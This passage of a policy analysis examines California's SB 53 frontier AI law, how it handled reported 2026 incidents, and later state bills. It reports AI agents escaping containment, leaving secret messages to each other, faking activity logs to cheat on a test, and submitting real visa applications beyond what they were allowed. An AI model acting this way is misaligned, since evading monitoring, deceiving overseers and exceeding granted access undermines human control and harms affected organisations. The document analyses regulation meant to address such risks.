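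The penalties have no adjustment for inflation either. With inflation at 3 percent a year, California's maximum of $1 million would be worth about $740,000 in today's money after ten years. The $500 million revenue threshold would also shrink in real terms, gradually bringing smaller companies under the heavier duties.

Legislators wrote in SB 53's findings that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, might one day pose a significant catastrophic risk, and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time". This is good evidence that they did not regard SB 53 as complete, but weaker evidence for the floor view, because it again concerns which models the law covers. No finding mentions adding audits or a required level of safety.

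A yearly report could still help supporters of stricter rules. It puts frontier AI before the legislature every January, and a sponsor could cite a state department's recommendation as a reason to reopen the law. That would reduce legislative fatigue, lawmakers' reluctance to return to a subject they have just legislated on. Opponents could use the same schedule to argue for delay, since another report will always be due within a year, and their argument would be stronger if the department recommended no change.

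### Advice compared with binding power

California considered two stronger ways of updating its thresholds. The first was in SB 1047, which would have required the Government Operations Agency to issue regulations updating the definition of a covered model by 1 January 2027 and every year afterwards. Newsom vetoed the bill. SB 53 instead calls for recommendations, which legislators are free to ignore, with the first due on the same date.

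The second was in SB 53 itself. Until the September 2025 amendments, the bill let the attorney general adjust by regulation which developers it covered. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists the removal of this power among the changes meant to address opponents' concerns. Elected legislators may be the right people to set the threshold, since it decides which companies can face penalties, but they could have overruled the attorney general at any time by passing a bill. The amendment's main effect is that the thresholds now stay where they are if legislators do nothing, whereas under the earlier text the attorney general could still have moved them.

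The European Union gives its regulator more discretion. As the committee's analysis explains, the AI Act treats models trained with 10^25 operations as posing systemic risk by default, so it would cover the efficient model in the example immediately. The regulator may also consider other measures, including a model's abilities and its number of users. A scientific panel can issue alerts about dangerous models that fall outside the numerical thresholds.

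None of these AI mechanisms has been in use long enough to show how well it works, but the 1987 ozone treaty is a useful comparison. Member governments could jointly decide to tighten the cuts on chemicals the treaty already covered, and the decision bound every member. Adding new chemicals required an amendment, which bound only the countries that ratified it. Governments used both procedures at their meeting in June 1990. The tighter cuts took effect about eight months later, in March 1991, while the amendment took more than two years, until August 1992.

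Both changes came from the same meeting and rested on much the same science, so the procedure explains much of the difference in speed. California's thresholds are like the new chemicals, since every change needs fresh consent from a legislature and a governor. The treaty record is less helpful on whether a binding power would make governments want stricter rules, because the treaty's governments already agreed on the phase-out in 1990.

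A sunset clause, under which a law expires on a set date unless legislators renew it, would put more pressure on them than a report does, but SB 53 has none. Renewal votes would give supporters of audits a regular chance to ask for them, but would also let opponents end the existing duties by blocking renewal. Newsom's veto of SB 1047 and the September amendments suggest that opponents had more influence than supporters in 2024 and 2025, so a sunset clause could easily have left California with fewer rules than it has now.

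### The first reports and rules

The California Department of Technology spent part of 2026 preparing its first review. Its page *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* invited the public to comment on the three definitions and said the department would consider only comments that arrived before 1 June. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face weeks after that deadline, so the comments the department agreed to consider cannot cover the attack, though the department can still take it into account.

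The first two California reports, one on the definitions and one summarizing incidents, are due on 1 January 2027. Neither had appeared by 7 August 2026, according to the state's tracking pages, California Agency Reports' *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code* for the definitions and *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* for the incident summary. Developers could already file incident reports and summaries of internal-use risk through the California Cybersecurity Integration Center.

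New York's office will not exist until 1 January 2027, according to PolicyRisk, so no company has yet had to follow a rule it made. The office's first annual report is due in January 2028. By then California's legislature will have had a full session to act on the Department of Technology's first recommendations.

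## The 2026 AI break-ins and California's plan for stronger rules

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped a supposedly isolated environment and broke into the AI hosting company Hugging Face. The emergency tested SB 53 months before California's first scheduled reports under the law. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports the state's account that about 700 agents attacked over roughly two and a half days. Hugging Face said the agents accessed five customer datasets and were apparently looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test.

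Other cases soon came out. Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their own agents had entered outside organisations' systems without permission, and Reuters tied OpenAI's agents to the hijacking of a German website in May, according to Mission Local. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes another episode, which Anthropic disclosed in October. The company wanted a model to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications there in May and August.

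On the floor view, events like these should lead to reports to the state that help legislators write stricter rules. California got proposals for stricter rules within months, but reports to the state did not prompt them.

### Why OpenAI did not have to report the attack

On 10 August Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. Mission Local does not report which part of the law's definition of a critical safety incident he relied on, but the four kinds of incident in that definition suggest his reasoning.

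The attack seems closest to a loss of control, but SB 53 counts that only if someone is killed or hurt, and the attack injured nobody. Access to five datasets is also far below the scale of harm the law calls catastrophic.

The remaining possibility is a model's deception of its developer. This can count even if it causes no harm, as long as it shows materially increased catastrophic risk and did not occur in a test designed to provoke it. The research nonprofit METR, one of two groups that OpenAI let investigate, found that the agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs.

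SB 53 excludes a model's deception of its developer only if it happens during an evaluation designed to test for that behaviour. Mission Local summarises the exclusion more broadly, as covering any incident during an evaluation, which would exclude the attack because OpenAI was evaluating the agents at the time. But OpenAI was testing how well the agents could hack, not whether they would falsify their logs, so the exclusion arguably did not apply. Whether the law covered the attack then depended on whether the deception showed a materially increased risk of catastrophe. OpenAI could say that it did not, because the agents were only trying to cheat on a test. A critic could reply that agents able to hide this attack from their developer might hide a far worse one. SB 53 does not define "materially", and the company makes the first judgement.

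Snow also spoke before METR's findings came out in late August. His office kept to its position when Mission Local asked about it for a September article. A spokesperson said the law was not meant to cover every security breach at an AI developer. That limit is sensible for ordinary data breaches, but in this case a developer had lost control of its own models.

Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan told the hearing it was "no secret" that when the law passed, no frontier company had met its reporting thresholds. Legislators had written the incident rules for models more dangerous than those of 2025. A year later such models arguably existed and had attacked another company, but officials still found nothing that OpenAI had to report.

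The public learned of the attack mainly from the companies involved. OpenAI announced it on 21 July, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), and published a longer report on 26 August. The outside investigators could examine only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI had detected irregular activity in May. OpenAI notified European Union authorities, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, but EU rules do not require an independent outside investigation either.

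Voluntary disclosure also left out many incidents. According to the state's complaint, OpenAI acknowledged more than 80 losses of control to state investigators but had publicly disclosed only 27, about a third of them.

### Whether SB 1047 would have covered it

Wiener told Mission Local that he believed SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered the attack. The bill's text supports him on reporting. It would have required developers to tell the attorney general within 72 hours about any safety incident that demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm. Qualifying incidents included a model acting autonomously without a user's request and a critical failure of technical controls, and developers would have had to report them even if no one was hurt.

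OpenAI's one argument against reporting would have been that the attack exposed weak containment but didn't increase the risk, since the containment had been just as weak the day before. Hardly any near miss would count under that reading, so Wiener's reading is better.

It is much less clear that SB 1047 would have prevented the attack. The bill's ban on unreasonably risky releases would not have stopped OpenAI from testing a model in-house, and OpenAI had not released one of the two models involved, according to CBS News. Annual audits would have begun in 2026, so the first auditor might not have finished by July. A shutdown capability helps only once somebody notices the problem, and the attorney general alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped. A court judging how careful OpenAI had been could have compared its safety protocol with those of similar developers.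 But Anthropic and Meta had also let agents escape, so the comparison might have helped OpenAI.

Nathan Calvin of Encode AI was more cautious than Wiener, telling Mission Local that with SB 1047 in force, the state "could have started" to set up mandatory audits. A former OpenAI employee estimated that the bill would have brought state AI policy forward by about two years. Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, members of Congress who had opposed the bill, said they had no regrets. Khanna still thinks the federal government should do the regulating.

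The governor's office did not address Wiener's claim. It pointed to SB 53, although the governor's emergency officials had already said the law did not cover the attack.

### The governor's order

Newsom changed course on 18 September. In *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, Kuang (2026) attributes the change to growing public alarm after the attacks and an Anthropic researcher's resignation over the technology's dangers. The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* cites agents that hacked other companies, in some cases undetected for months, and individuals' apparent attempts to make bioweapons with AI products. It describes SB 53 as having set "baseline requirements".

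Newsom gave the state's Government Operations Agency until 16 November to report on whether four changes to the law were technically feasible and likely to work:

- placing independent verification organizations, private bodies that the state certifies, inside large developers' laboratories to carry out regular audits;
- having the safety frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments that companies already file independently verified;
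- requiring a "kill switch" for frontier models, with continuing checks that it works;
- widening the definition of a critical safety incident to include a range of losses of control, covering those that companies had recently reported.

A wider definition would close the gap Snow had described at the hearing. The kill switch came from the bill Newsom had vetoed, though CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* stressed that the order did not make companies install one. The order put no new duty on any developer, but it set 2027 deadlines for state agencies to carry out SB 813 and AB 1405, the two laws on independent assessment that Newsom had just signed.

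*Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order* (2026) named four advisers. Jason Goldman was the first White House chief digital officer, and Alondra Nelson had been acting director of the White House science office. Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University works on legal and regulatory systems for AI, and Rob Reich of Stanford University studies the governance of frontier science. None of them had led the working group behind the 2025 "trust but verify" report.

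All four praised the project when they joined, and Nelson said the question was "not whether to govern AI, but how". Their support for stricter rules two months later is therefore weak evidence that a neutral panel would have reached the same conclusions. They were better placed to advise on how such rules could work.

### What the November report recommends

Newsom released the agency's 85-page report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, on 18 November. The comparison below separates existing law from the report's proposals, which the legislature would have to enact. It draws on the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) and CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*.

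| Subject | California law in early December 2026 | Recommended in November 2026 | Earlier California proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety standards | Each large developer writes its own framework | The state sets baseline standards | SB 1047: no release at unreasonable risk |
| Independent testing | Not required | Required during training, development and deployment | SB 1047: yearly audits; SB 53 draft: audits from 2030 |
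| Shutdown | Not required | Large developers must show they can do it, and the state can order it | SB 1047: shutdown capability |
| Incidents to report | Mostly those that have caused harm | A wider range | SB 53 draft: some events without harm |
| Usual reporting deadline | 15 days | 48 hours | SB 1047: 72 hours |
| Whistleblower protection | Employees who work on safety risks | Contractors and former employees as well | SB 53 draft: contractors |
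| AI that builds AI | Summaries of risk from internal use | Disclosure of the computing used, and a power to impose limits | None in either bill |

State-set standards would be the biggest departure from SB 53, because auditors would no longer have to judge a company only by its own promises. Under the proposal, licensed verification organizations would turn the state's standards into tests and give regulators their unredacted findings, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. The standards would apply to all AI companies according to the governor's summary, but to major developers of advanced models according to UA.News. Legislators would have to settle this, since a rule for five large companies would be much easier to administer than one for every AI startup in California.

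Auditors also need to be independent of the companies they test. Rif Saurous of METR told a state Senate hearing in October that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the laboratories so they keep getting work. The report recommends that the state consider assigning auditors itself and have the power to revoke their licences.

Saxena explains in *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days* that the shutdown power is meant for an emergency in which a developer cannot or will not contain its system. Officials would need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or a serious risk of losing human control. Their order would take effect at once, but the company could challenge it in court. The state would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the threat and lift the order once the danger had passed. The Office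 of Emergency Services would then investigate.

This power would probably have made little difference in July. The attack lasted about 60 hours. Even a company that noticed the agents at the start could have waited until the attack was nearly over and still met the 48-hour reporting deadline. A state order would be more useful in a slower emergency, or against a company that knew about the danger and refused to act.

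The report recommends that the state hold in reserve the power to cap recursive self-improvement, or AI that builds better AI. Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) cites Charlie Bullock of the policy group LawAI as noting that the report includes a ban, but the report says, "We do not recommend that the state impose a cap immediately," as quoted on a campaign site, AI Special Session's *Newsom*. The campaign wants a cap now because it may be too late to act by the time the danger is clear. Developers would also have to disclose how much computing they use to automate AI development, which would help the state judge when a cap was needed.

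### From recommendations to bills

None of these proposals had become law by 1 December. On 23 November, Newsom had said that his administration had drafted the legislation and wanted it passed within 30 days. He expected that the next administration would otherwise get it done "five, six months later", according to KALW's *Newsom lays out some goals for last six weeks in office* (2026).

In KALW's *Newsom raises possibility of calling special legislative session for wildfire liability* (2026), the legislative expert Chris Micheli thought it unlikely that Newsom could get a special session before Governor-elect Xavier Becerra takes office on 4 January. Micheli explained that every pending bill had died when the two-year session ended on 30 November. The new legislature was due to meet for about two hours on 7 December and then break until 4 January.

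Newsom instead announced that he would issue another order, so agencies could start preparing for laws that had not yet passed. CalMatters' *Newsom plans executive order to fast-track AI safety laws* (2026) reported his claim that four lawmakers, whom he did not name, had drafted bills based on the recommendations. Senator Josh Becker has proposed a bill to pace AI development, and Senator Jerry McNerney has proposed one that would set safety standards and require evaluations.

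Becerra called the report "a starting point that I will build on". He promised standards, independent verification, full incident reporting and "real shutdown authority", but his list did not include limits on recursive self-improvement. The omission may not be significant, but those limits are the only part of the plan with no precedent in SB 1047 or SB 53, so they could easily be the first part dropped.

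Anthropic's response was also selective. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, now the company's chief global affairs officer, was encouraged that the report advanced discussion of issues such as independent evaluation. He promised to keep working with California's leaders, but the remarks CalMatters reported did not commit Anthropic to accepting a state shutdown power or a cap. Outside groups went further. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project urged Newsom and the legislature to enact the recommendations at once.

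### How much SB 53 contributed

SB 53 did not delay the governor for long. He ordered the review 39 days after Snow's testimony, although his office had cited the law in between when asked about the veto.

The law also gave legislators a specific definition to fix. Because SB 53 defined a reportable incident, a committee could ask a state official whether the attack was one, and he had to say publicly that it was not. The following month Newsom asked for a definition that would cover such attacks. This helps the floor view, although its supporters had expected the law's reporting system to supply the evidence for stricter rules. The evidence came instead from company announcements, outside researchers and the attorney general's investigation.

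The shock of the break-ins probably mattered more than California's experience with its transparency law. Most of the November plan had already appeared in SB 1047 or in early drafts of SB 53, so the state did not need a year of that experience to think of it. At the federal level, where no comparable law existed, the White House's AI task force responded to Anthropic's October disclosure by saying that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models, Hoefer reports. Federal agencies also published voluntary practices for handling such incidents.

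California's plan is far stricter than that, but SB 53 may not be the reason. The legislature had passed SB 1047 before SB 53, and many people expect Newsom to run for president, which gives him a motive to contrast himself with Donald Trump on AI.

None of this refutes the ceiling view. Its supporters can accept that a big enough accident will push legislators past a weak law, as in the invented example where a strict law suddenly became more valuable. A weak law could hold back stronger rules for months and stop doing so only after 700 agents attack a company. The bills that legislators considered between September 2025 and July 2026 are a better test of the ceiling view, because SB 53 was already law and no emergency was pushing legislators to go further.

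## Whether the first laws made later state bills harder to pass

In the nearly ten months between the signing of SB 53 and OpenAI's announcement of the Hugging Face attack, at least seven states besides California and New York had frontier AI bills in their legislatures. Illinois enacted one that goes further than SB 53. Bills in Utah and Nebraska died, but the recorded objections to them had little to do with California's law. The best evidence that SB 53 slowed later bills comes from California, where legislators apparently did not return to mandatory audits of frontier developers until after the attack.

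### How a first law could get in the way

Opponents of a new bill can claim that it is unnecessary or premature because an earlier law covers the subject. A lobbyist might tell a committee that SB 53 already makes developers manage catastrophic risk, and that legislators should see how it works before they require audits. This "already regulated" argument gives an undecided legislator a respectable reason to vote no. Someone has to make the argument for it to affect a bill, so it should appear in opposition letters, testimony, floor debates or veto messages. It could also affect bills in other states, since people in every state can read the frameworks SB 53 requires.

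Legislative fatigue can stop later bills without anyone arguing against them. A sponsor who has used up a year's favours on one AI bill turns to housing, a committee chair gives hearing time to neglected subjects, and campaigners concentrate on making the first law work. The only evidence is a bill that no one introduces or a hearing that no one schedules. Fatigue should be strongest in California and New York, where the same legislators had just passed frontier laws. Illinois legislators had never passed one, so they had little reason to be tired of the subject.

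### What opponents argued

In March, the technology trade association CCIA (2026) came close to the "already regulated" argument when it opposed Connecticut's SB 5, a broad AI bill with a section on frontier models. "Existing laws already address many aspects of AI," it wrote, and it asked legislators to deal only with "clearly defined gaps". But it was referring to general laws on consumer protection, civil rights, privacy and product liability. It did not mention SB 53 or the RAISE Act, although governors had signed both by then.

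Two weeks later, CCIA (2026) opposed Nebraska's LB 1083, saying that its definitions were vague and that it would add to a patchwork of state rules and allow lawsuits. Again, CCIA did not suggest that California had already solved the problem.

Opponents were citing general laws before any state had a law on frontier AI. R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges New York Lawmakers to Avoid Heavy-Handed AI Mandates* reproduces a letter in which trade groups asked New York legislators to reject the original RAISE bill and instead enforce "existing laws against harmful misuse." CCIA could therefore have made its Connecticut argument even if SB 53 had never passed.

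In Illinois the main objection was to audits. NetChoice (2026) testified against SB 315 on 26 May, arguing that there were no certified auditors, recognised standards or established methods for auditing the safety of frontier models. It asked legislators to delete the audit clause or first commission a study of whether such audits were feasible. This was an argument for delay, but it was based on a shortage of auditors and would have been just as strong without SB 53, which NetChoice did not mention in its testimony.

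Two people did cite SB 53 itself in 2026, though neither was opposing a new bill. Newsom's spokesperson pointed to it when a reporter asked about the 2024 veto. Wiener, who wrote the law, said in February that it was too new to judge, which is the "premature" half of the argument.

Trade associations probably avoided arguing that California's law is working well because doing so would have undercut their main complaint to Connecticut, that state AI laws form a harmful patchwork. Legislators could also have replied that Connecticut should then copy California. The argument is more useful to a governor defending his record than to a lobbyist who wants fewer state laws.

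Letters and testimony are only part of the record. Someone may have made the argument in a floor debate, a veto message or a private meeting, and legislators can act on it without hearing it from anyone. But CCIA and NetChoice had good opportunities to make it in writing, and they made other arguments instead.

### The bills that followed

IAPP's *Five trends in the new state AI legislative session* lists frontier bills in Illinois, Massachusetts, Michigan, Nebraska, Tennessee and Utah. It found that the Massachusetts bill reproduced California's text, while most of the others would have expanded on it. Connecticut brings the number of states to seven. The *US state AI governance legislation tracker* also categorizes bills from Virginia and Vermont as frontier bills but doesn't give their outcomes.

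In the comparison below, the earlier laws count as a template if a later bill used their thresholds or wording, and as an excuse if opponents cited them against the bill.

| Bill | What it added to California's model | Outcome | Main argument against it | Role of the earlier laws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Yearly independent audits | Signed 6 July 2026 | No auditors or audit standards exist | Template |
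| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Rules for auditors, but no duty to have an audit | Signed 9 September 2026 | More patchwork; too few experts to set the standards | Neither |
| Utah HB 286 | Child protection plans for chatbots | Died in the House, March 2026 | Conflict with the White House's AI agenda; national security | Template |
| Nebraska LB 1083 | Duties for large chatbot providers; attorney general could update the definitions | Committee replaced the text; died April 2026 | Vague terms, patchwork, lawsuits | Template |
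| Connecticut SB 5 | Rules on chatbots, employment and labelling AI content | Became law in 2026 | General laws already apply; patchwork | Template for coverage |
| Massachusetts S. 2630 | Little or nothing | Not law by July 2026 | Unclear | Template |
| Michigan HB 4668 | Independent audits | Not law by July 2026 | Unclear | Neither |

The Carnegie Endowment was already describing Michigan's bill in July 2025, more than two months before Newsom signed SB 53, so California's law cannot have inspired the bill, as is sometimes claimed. The law could have hurt the bill's chances later, but nothing on record suggests that it did.

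Carnegie discussed three state frontier bills that month, in California, New York and Michigan. It did not attempt a full count, so the comparison with at least seven states in 2026 is rough. Still, if SB 53 had persuaded other states that the issue was settled, fewer of them should have taken it up.

Connecticut was debating AI legislation before SB 53 existed. IAPP's *Notable AI privacy bills hit finish line* describes SB 5 as a compromise that followed three years of debate and a veto threat against a separate bill in 2024. Governor Ned Lamont had opposed earlier attempts but announced that he would sign this one, according to LexBlog. The bill's frontier thresholds resemble those in Illinois, so some of its terms probably came from the earlier laws. Those laws may also have made the frontier section easier for Lamont to accept, but the bill covered so many other subjects that his change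 of position is weak evidence about frontier rules in particular.

### Illinois copied the template and added audits

Senator Mary Edly-Allen began with a bill that closely resembled California's law. The Illinois General Assembly's *SB3312* (2026) summarises the bill, which she filed on 3 February. It had the same categories of developer, a yearly framework duty and a state agency to recommend new definitions. It also proposed a public computing service, ILCompute, similar to the public computing cluster in California's plans. The summary lists no audits, but by May she was sponsoring SB 315, which kept most of the California template and added audits.

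The House sponsor, Daniel Didech, used the earlier laws to reassure people. In The Center Square's *AI safety regulations advance in Springfield, despite industry concern* (2026), he described the bill as nearly the same as those in New York and California. Legislators worried about driving companies away could see that two larger states had already imposed most of the same duties. This precedent made the whole bill politically easier to support, including its one large new duty, as supporters of the floor view had predicted.

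Schweikert (2026) reported in *Illinois Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Accountability Bill* that the Senate passed the bill by 52 votes to 5 and the House by 110 to 0 on 27 May. A week earlier, TechNet, a trade group of technology executives, had complained to a committee that private auditors would make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards or certification. Didech answered that small specialist firms and large accounting firms could do the work. Legislators kept the audits but clarified who could conduct them, protected companies' confidential information and postponed the start from 2027 to 2028. They also specified that the bill gave private citizens no new right to sue.

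The audit duty Illinois enacted closely resembles the one California's legislators had to remove from SB 53 in September 2025, though it begins two years earlier than California's would have. The auditor must have access to all the materials reasonably needed for the work. The audit report must state whether the company has substantially complied with the act, explain any material deviation, assess the company's internal controls and disclose the auditor's conflicts of interest. According to Mondaq, the company must also publish a high-level summary within 30 days of receiving the report and give the full report to the state's emergency agency or attorney general on request.

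The rest of the Illinois law stays close to the template, including its weaknesses. It uses California's four kinds of critical safety incident, so it probably would not have covered the Hugging Face attack either. It also lets each company write its own framework, so auditors will mostly check whether a company kept promises it chose for itself.

NetChoice's testimony suggests that Illinois may have considered going further. NetChoice opposed a ban on deploying models that posed an "unreasonable catastrophic risk", but neither Mondaq nor the National Law Review lists such a ban in the signed act. If a draft did contain one, California, New York and Illinois have all now dropped deployment bans from their frontier AI legislation. In that case, the template made it easier for Illinois to require outside checks on compliance but did not help it set a required level of safety.

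Davis Wright Tremaine notes that the law also added a clause reserving AI regulation to the state. So although the law raised the standard for developers, it prevents Chicago and every other local government in Illinois from setting stricter rules.

### Utah and the White House

Utah's HB 286 used California's revenue and computing thresholds and its 15-day and 24-hour deadlines for reporting incidents. Its sponsor, Republican Doug Fiefia, added child protection plans for chatbots that minors were likely to use, fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations, and double back pay for employees whose companies punished them for raising concerns. A House committee voted 8 to 0 in favour of the bill on 27 January, with two members absent (Utah House of Representatives, 2026).

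The House then "circled" the bill, or put it on hold, on 5 February, according to FastDemocracy's *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (2026). A week later, the White House Office of Intergovernmental Affairs sent the state Senate's majority leader a one-sentence memo, *Opposition to Utah HB 286* (2026), which calls the bill "unfixable" and contrary to the administration's AI agenda.

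The memo cannot have caused the hold, which came first. But Model Republic's *Utah's AI bill is everything David Sacks asked for* reported that White House officials had also spoken to Fiefia directly several times over a few weeks, urging him to drop the bill and telling him that no changes would make it acceptable. The pressure may have begun before the hold, and it almost certainly helped keep the bill on hold.

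House Speaker Mike Schultz, explaining why the House would not proceed, told reporters that he could understand the administration's concerns about states writing rules that touched on national security, according to Utah News Dispatch's *As White House blocks Utah AI bill, other chatbot and deepfake regulations* (2026). He promised that the House would keep studying HB 286 and pass a separate bill on companion chatbots. The House returned HB 286 to its Rules Committee on 3 March, and BillTrack50 (2026) lists it among the bills not passed on 6 March. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the bill died in the Senate, but the legislative history reproduced by the Better Utah Institute shows that it never left the House.

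In objecting to the bill, Schultz deferred to Washington, which he could have done even if California had never passed a law. He did not argue that Utahns already benefited from California's. Fiefia took his text from SB 53, but that law seems to have had no part in his bill's defeat. Fiefia also kept his voters' support after opposing the White House, beating a sitting state senator in the Republican primary in June with 69.5 percent of the vote.

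### Nebraska chose a different AI problem

Nebraska's LB 1083 followed California's SB 53 so closely that both set the first yearly review of definitions for 1 January 2027. Senator Tanya Storer's bill was stronger in one respect, because it would have let the attorney general update the definitions rather than only recommend changes. California had deleted a similar power from SB 53. The Nebraska bill would also have required chatbot providers with at least 10 million monthly users in the United States to publish child protection plans and report incidents involving children.

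Nobody testified against the bill at its February hearing. The Nebraska Legislature's *Committee Statement* (2026) lists eight supporters, including Storer and a representative of the state's attorney general. The committee advanced the bill by 7 votes to 0, but with an amendment that replaced its entire text with another senator's bill on chatbots with human-like features. LegiScan's *NE LB1083* (2026) shows the amendment on 24 March, six days after CCIA's letter, and an indefinite postponement on 17 April.

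Despite the timing, the committee probably didn't replace the text of LB 1083 to satisfy CCIA. CCIA had complained that LB 1083 would let employees sue their employers, but the chatbot bill that replaced it would have let any affected adult, or the parent of an affected child, sue for between $100 and $10,000 per incident. It would also have required platforms to put users' wellbeing ahead of profit.

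The committee was willing to regulate AI strictly, so the vote doesn't look like fatigue either. It chose to address harm to children rather than catastrophic risk. Some members may have felt that California was already dealing with frontier models and that Nebraska should focus on chatbots. But the committee gave no reason, and legislators in a state without a frontier developer could easily have made the same choice even if SB 53 did not exist.

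### California built a system for auditors

SB 813 is the best sign that California's legislators were still somewhat willing to legislate on AI safety after SB 53. Senator Jerry McNerney introduced it in February 2025, before SB 53 contained any disclosure duties. FastDemocracy's *California AI Standards and Safety Commission* shows that the Senate passed it by 31 votes to 7 on 27 January 2026, four months after Newsom signed SB 53. But the bill dealt with voluntary assessment, which is politically much easier than a mandate.

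For the July hearing on SB 813, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2026) listed the state's recent attempts to require AI audits. These attempts covered automated decisions, health care and companion chatbots, and two chatbot bills requiring yearly audits were still pending. Only one item, a clause deleted from SB 53 in 2025, would have required frontier developers to undergo audits.

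The list fits the ceiling view better than anything in Illinois, Utah or Nebraska does. Legislators in Sacramento kept proposing audits for other kinds of AI but apparently left frontier developers alone once SB 53 had passed. Any fatigue was therefore limited to the subject they had just legislated on and did not extend to AI or audits in general.

Other explanations are also plausible. Newsom had vetoed a bill with frontier audits in 2024, and a sponsor could reasonably have decided to wait for his successor, as Wiener suggested he would. The committee concluded that the main obstacle was the lack of rules on who could audit and by what standards. It quoted a letter in which the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet, CCIA and another trade group called the AI auditing profession "virtually non-existent". The committee also wrote that the missing audit requirement was "becoming more significant"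 as other states and the industry moved toward independent evaluation, so it did not treat SB 53 as having settled the matter.

SB 813 and AB 1405, which Newsom signed on 9 September, address the obstacle the committee had identified. Mondaq explains that from 2029 anyone who sells audits of AI systems' compliance with California law must register with the state. Auditors may not check their own earlier work or have a financial interest that would compromise their judgement, and they must keep their records for ten years. An auditor that shows special expertise in AI risk can also apply to become an independent verification organization. Developers do not have to hire an auditor or a verification organization, but they have a legal incentive to do so, because a company sued over harm from its model can present its audit as relevant evidence, though a court need not treat it as conclusive.

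TechNet's position suggests the obstacle is harder to fix than the committee hoped. In May it objected to Illinois's audits because no standards or certifications existed. By July it was opposing a California bill to create them, arguing that California's standards would add to a "growing patchwork" and might conflict with the chatbot audits under negotiation. The two positions are consistent only if TechNet would accept nothing short of national or international standards. The shortage of auditors may therefore be partly a real problem and partly a convenient objection, and solving it would not necessarily win over the people who raised it.

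The two laws could also give opponents a new version of the "already regulated" argument. A CBS News headline about the signing described them as "requiring independent audits", though they do not. A legislator who believed the headline might see no need for a mandate. This had not happened by early December, since Newsom asked for a review of mandatory verification nine days after signing the laws. But the confusion shows how a voluntary scheme can get credit for more than it does, which was enough to block a stricter law in the earlier numerical example.

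### Whether campaigners were ready to stop

The clearest published suggestion of fatigue concerns campaigners rather than legislators. MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation, wrote in *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* that after the California and New York laws, AI safety campaigners had looked ready to spend a year away from "big political battles" and focus on implementing SB 53. The firm was surprised when Illinois then adopted an audit requirement that campaigners had failed to get into either earlier law.

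MultiState did not name anyone who planned to rest, and at least one group kept campaigning. The Secure AI Project, which had sponsored SB 53, sent a witness to Nebraska in February and supported the audits in Illinois. But the movement is small, so if campaigners spend a year helping California's agencies read risk summaries, they will have fewer people to draft bills elsewhere. There will be no way to count the bills that go undrafted as a result.

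New York's legislature also had to spend more time on the RAISE Act in early 2026, when both houses voted again to make the changes Hochul had demanded. Having just passed the law twice, the second time in a weaker form, legislators there had more reason than most to leave the subject alone.

### How much weight the Illinois vote can bear

Transparency laws in two large states did not stop Illinois from adding audits, but there is no way to know what Illinois would have done in 2026 without SB 53. It might have passed nothing because it had no text to copy, or it might have written a stronger law.

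Illinois's law is more informative than California's later auditor laws because Illinois legislators were not reacting to the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. They voted in May, and Governor Pritzker signed the bill on 6 July, five days before the attack began and about two weeks before the public heard of it. In California, AB 1405 was still on the Senate Appropriations Committee's suspense file on 1 July, a list of costly bills that the committee holds until it decides which should proceed. SB 813 could take effect only if AB 1405 also passed. Both became law after the break-ins, so nobody can tell whether they would have passed otherwise.

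Illinois was also a good place to test the "already regulated" argument, because California's law already bound the companies that SB 315 covers. A copy of that law would have added little beyond a third attorney general to enforce much the same duties. That may have given sponsors a reason to include something new, in which case California's law made SB 315 stronger by covering the basics first.

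If passing the first laws caused legislative fatigue, it would show in California and New York. Neither legislature seems to have added a substantive mandate for frontier developers between September 2025 and July 2026. But ten months is a short time, and a legislature that had passed no frontier law in 2025 might also have added none.

The near-unanimous vote also limits what can be learned from Illinois. OpenAI and Anthropic supported SB 315, so legislators had little to lose by passing it. A weak law is most likely to block a strict one when the strict one would have barely passed, and a vote of 110 to 0 is not close. Illinois shows that legislators will go beyond a transparency law when the largest developers agree, but only a bill those companies fought could show whether legislators will do so over their objections.

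## What AI companies did when stronger rules were proposed

Parts of the industry fought the stricter bills that followed transparency laws, as one would expect if companies had accepted those laws to prevent further regulation. But OpenAI and Anthropic both supported Illinois's SB 315, which included yearly audits, and both later backed further bills in California.

A company's endorsement of a bill can mean very little. The company may wait until legislators have removed whatever it disliked or until the bill is certain to pass, or it may support a bill that only requires what it already does. Endorsements are most informative when they come early and the bill would burden the company.

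| Proposal | Who supported it, and when | Stage it had reached | New duties for the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Anthropic, 8 September 2025 | Audits already cut; three weeks before signing | Few |
| California SB 53 | OpenAI, after 29 September 2025 | Already law | Few |
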